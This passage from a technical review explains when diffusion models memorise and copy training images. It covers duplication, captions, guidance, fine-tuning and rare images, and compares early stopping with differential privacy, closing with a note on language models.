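López Amado and colleagues tested duplication on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They repeated 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times, with eight images at each level of repetition. After 500,000 steps, 33% of the model's samples were copies of these images, which made up only about 20% of the training set, counting repeats. The other samples were still good, with an FID of 4.70, compared with 3.90 for a model trained without the duplicates. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes the same mixture of copied duplicates and new samples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

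López Amado and colleagues measured the critical scale, the highest noise level at which the denoiser retains an image. Its median was 0.14 for images that occurred once, about the same as for unseen images. For images with eight or more copies, the group medians lay between 1.04 and 1.43. The run lasted 8 steps per training example. If k copies shorten the time to memorise an image by a factor of k, an image with eight copies had the equivalent of 64 steps. The result is therefore consistent with this model needing between 8 and 64 steps per example to memorise an image that occurs once. Favero and colleagues found a value under 16 on CIFAR-10, though for a network ten times as large. But López Amado and colleagues measured only the final model, so they could not test whether doubling the copies halves the time. Several studies of language models, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues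 review, found that models memorise duplicated text earlier in training, which supports the direction of the effect but not the factor of k.

Most of the images Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. Their search concentrated on highly duplicated images, so it could have missed copied images with fewer duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues found that closely matched images occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a typical image. These counts look too low for duplication alone to explain the copying. At 10 steps per example, an image with 100 copies among Stable Diffusion's 160 million images would still need 16 million steps, a very long run for an image model. Large batches may shorten the delay, as they did in Marion and Wu's experiments, and captions may also contribute to copying.

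### Captions

For a caption c, the exact minimiser is still a weighted average of the training images. López Amado and colleagues show that the caption changes only the weights:

weight of yᵢ ∝ wᵢ(c) exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where wᵢ(c) is the probability of image yᵢ given the caption. During sampling, a caption therefore acts like extra copies. If it fits 1,000 images equally well, each has a prior weight of 0.001. If it belongs to a single image, that image has a weight of 1, and the exact denoiser returns it at every noise level, however large the training set is. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, similarly describe conditioning as a restriction on the examples that contribute to a sample.

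The analogy with copies is weaker during training. An image with a rare caption still contributes only 1/n of the loss, so the kernel argument gives no reason to expect a speed-up that grows in proportion to k. It suggests a speed-up at low noise instead. Without a caption, the network can recognise a training image only from nearby noisy pixels, and it has to learn opposite corrections on either side of the image, which takes a time of order n/σ^ν. With a unique caption, it can learn to move the estimate towards the image whenever that caption appears, and this one correction works for all noisy versions of the image. The factor 1/σ^ν then drops out, so the time is of order n even at low noise. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the network can easily distinguish the caption from all the others.

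Experiments show that captions affect copying, but none tests this scaling. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* describes models that return nearly the same training image from its caption whatever the random seed. Somepalli and colleagues found that certain key phrases were enough to trigger copies. When Majhi and Bagchi audited images generated from randomly altered prompts, they no longer detected two thirds of the images they had certified. However, López Amado and colleagues found some images that Stable Diffusion retains without any caption.

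Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect. At each noise level, the guided sampler follows the gradient of

log p(x) + w log[p(x | c)/p(x)],

where w is the guidance strength. If a caption makes some region ten times as probable, guidance with w = 3 turns that factor into 1,000.

### Fine-tuning on a small set

Developers often adapt a large pretrained model to a few thousand images or fewer, each with its own caption. Favero and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, training its U-Net for 262,144 steps on 8,192 captioned web images from LAION, in batches of 16. They kept the text encoder and the image-compressing autoencoder fixed. Training and validation loss fell together at first, then separated at a time proportional to n, the number of training images.

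The team used copy-detection features to compare 200 generated images from each of two checkpoints with their nearest training images. At 8,192 steps, the early-stopping point, the generated images were about as varied as the data. By the end of training, their similarity to the nearest training images had doubled, and some were clear replicas.

The early checkpoint comes after one step per training image, or 16 passes through the data. In the experiments that trained from scratch, copying began after roughly 10 to 300 steps per image. If copying here really begins near one step per image, someone who fine-tunes on 100 pictures with the same settings has about 100 steps before it starts. That is a rough extrapolation, because the learning rate was low and constant and other settings would change the figure. Both the pretraining data and the 8,192 images came from LAION, so the model may already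 have been trained on some of them. A sample of 200 could also easily contain no copies if the copy rate were below about 1.5%.

Many developers fine-tune a model by training only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation increased with the rank of these matrices, the number of independent directions in which they can change the model's weights. A low rank may therefore lengthen the safe window but weaken the adaptation.

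### Typical and unusual images

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining images equally safe, but researchers disagree about which are most at risk. Merger and Goldt argue that isolated images are. In their theory, a model memorises the area around a point x when

n · p(x) < 1,

where p(x) is the probability that a random example falls within a certain distance of x. The area then contains less than one training example on average, so there is nothing to blend. The result holds for kernel density estimates in very high dimension, with n growing exponentially in the dimension. Their CIFAR-10 models behaved similarly, though the change was gradual. Samples near isolated training images were copies more often, and the models copied trucks and cars more than ships and aeroplanes, whose blue backgrounds make them resemble one another.

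Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the opposite order. In their grammar experiments, every training string was unique, but those made of common parts appeared in the samples earlier in training than those made of rare parts. Faces with common combinations of attributes also appeared before faces with unusual combinations.

The two teams measured different things, which may resolve much of the conflict. Merger and Goldt assigned each sample to its nearest training image and asked how often it was a copy. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when each training example first appeared among a fixed number of samples, which also depends on how often the model generates anything of that kind. A model could reproduce a strange photograph whenever it gets near it and still almost never get near it. López Amado and colleagues' formula for the exact denoiser separates the two effects. For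 an image with a share θ of the data and a single neighbour at distance d, the critical scale is roughly

d/√(2 ln(1/θ)).

Doubling the distance doubles it, whereas extra copies raise it only slightly. An isolated image can therefore be stored firmly but seldom sampled, which happens to protect it from being copied unless a caption leads the sampler to it.

### What early stopping cannot promise

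Anyone who relies on early stopping for privacy needs it to protect unusual images too, but score stability does not guarantee this because it is an average over examples. Suppose training on an example changes the score near it by 100 for one example in 50,000 and by zero for the rest. The average squared change is 10,000/50,000 = 0.2, so δ, its square root, is only about 0.45.

Differential privacy rules out such exceptions. It requires that for any two data sets differing in one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

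P(model 1 is in S) ≤ e^a P(model 2 is in S) + b,

where a and b are small constants fixed in advance. With a = 0.1 and b close to zero, adding a photograph can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. This applies to every photograph, however unusual, and to anything an outsider computes from the model, with any prompt. Score stability also concerns only the score near the example, averaged over noise levels, rather than everything the model might reveal.

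To obtain this guarantee, developers usually clip the gradient of each example separately and add noise to the sum, which typically lowers image quality. Dockhorn and colleagues proposed training diffusion models this way in 2022. Early stopping involves neither clipping nor added noise. Even differential privacy weakens when examples are duplicated, because the factor for k copies is e^(ka). With a = 0.1 and 100 copies, the factor is about 22,000, so developers still have to remove duplicates.

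A model that copies few training images can also leak information about the rest. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only a small fraction of the images, but tests for whether an image had been in the training set revealed information about all of them. A low average copy rate also doesn't remove the copyright problem if the few copied images are protected. Of the images the team recovered from Stable Diffusion, 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use, and another 61% had no notice but might still be protected. Early stopping lowers the chance of copying a typical image, but developers who use it should still remove near-duplicates and test the most repeated and most unusual images by prompting the model with their captions.

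### Language models

Much of this probably also applies to autoregressive language models, which predict one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If such a model minimised its training loss exactly, sampling from the beginning of a text would also reproduce the training set. According to the review by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, duplication is a major cause of memorisation in these models, and several studies find that rare or atypical texts are overrepresented among those memorised. It is less clear whether the time before copying grows in proportion to n during repeated passes. The scorelet argument relies on Gaussian noise around each example, which next-token training lacks. Wang, Finn and Liu found separate times for learning and copying in GPT-type models, but only on parity patterns, which are far simpler than language. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open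 whether next-token models also copy common examples first.
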